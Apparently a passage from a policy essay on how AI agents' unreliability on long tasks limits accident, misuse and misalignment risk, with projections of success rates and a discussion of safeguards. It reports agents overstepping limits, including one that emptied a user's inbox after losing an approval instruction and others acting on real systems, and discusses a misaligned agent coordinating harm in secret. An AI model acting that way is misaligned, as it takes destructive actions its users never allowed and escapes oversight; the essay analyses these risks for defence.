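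Irreversible steps can help either attackers or defenders. If a harmful project requires a step that can be tried only once and has a 10% chance of success, the project's chance of success can't exceed 10%, however often other steps are retried. But if the attacker succeeds and the result is irreversible, defenders who notice a day later can't undo it. For an accidental payment, irreversibility only does harm, because the mistake can't be corrected. Anthropic's report separates reversible from irreversible threats when it assesses its safeguards, which makes sense because monitoring that works after the fact can help only with the reversible ones.

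### Whether the limit lasts

Unreliability limits the risk less as agents' time horizons grow. How quickly this limit weakens depends on how success rates fall as tasks get longer, which is disputed. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person a year, or 2,000 hours, and the best agents' 50% horizon is 40 hours (one working week, as in METR's November result) and keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

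| Curve | Success now | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | practically zero | 1 in 55,000 | 3% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 16% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 2% | 6% | 17% |

If 300 independent attempts were made now, none would succeed under a constant hazard. The chance of at least one success would be 19% under the Weibull curve, and at least one success would be almost certain under the logistic curve. Within a year, however, all three curves give a chance of several per cent or more.

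There are good reasons to think the table is too pessimistic. Agents do worse at work that needs judgement than at METR's tasks. If harmful projects are more like OpenAI's internal work, and if the whole 33-fold gap that Naam calculated is real, agents would reach the same success rates about 18 months later. Defenders also get better agents and can use them to find weaknesses before attackers do. They can also add steps to the attacker's task by requiring approvals and separating systems, whereas a benchmark task stays the same length.

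The trend could also be faster than the table assumes. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks from 8 months to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

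A human attacker may also not need one agent to complete the whole procedure, because the attacker could divide a harmful project into checkable parts, as MAKER's designers did with their puzzle. This is much harder for an agent acting in secret, which has to plan the division itself and coordinate the parts without attracting attention.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to confidently set an upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. If developers slow down deliberately, unreliability will limit the risk for longer, but the protection will come from their decision rather than from anything inherent in long tasks.

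### Fewer accidents and more capable misuse

Greater reliability reduces the number of ordinary accidents only if people don't respond by giving agents much more work. Suppose the failure rate of an agent that makes payments falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its owner raises the number of runs from 300 to 3,000. The expected number of accidents stays at three, and each may now involve a larger payment.

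Some accidents become worse when the agent is more capable. In the four incidents that Anthropic described, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so it carried out its task against real systems. A less capable agent would have been less likely to get into those systems. Better execution cannot prevent this kind of accident, because the agent is mistaken about its situation.

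How much unreliability limits deliberate misuse depends on who is directing the agent. An expert can notice and correct the agent's mistakes, so unreliability mainly slows the expert down. Someone without those skills has to rely on the agent to finish by itself. Greater reliability therefore helps unskilled attackers most, who probably far outnumber experts.

A misaligned agent acting alone gets the least help from people, so unreliability limits it the most, and making agents more reliable would remove the most protection in this case. But an agent that sometimes loses instructions will sometimes lose the ones that keep it safe, as happened when the agent that emptied Yue's inbox lost the instruction to wait for approval. In AISI's exercise, agents stayed within bounds in 112 of 122 runs. Making agents keep to their limits more consistently would reduce both accidents and harmful plans,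 without making them any better at long attacks.

The effect on risk also depends on whether developers improve the model or the system around it. Higher step accuracy makes the model more useful to everyone who has it, including people who misuse it. A two-day hold on payments gives an accounts clerk time to catch a mistake or a deliberate theft, without making the model more useful to attackers. External checkers can help both a firm that wants to catch its own agent's errors and an attacker who builds one. Attackers often don't need to build a checker, because they can see whether an attempt to enter a system worked.

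Firms cannot impose such controls on a model that an attacker runs without them. AISI found in July that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, attackers will be able to run models with cybersecurity skills similar to a new closed model's within months of its release, without the developer monitoring them.
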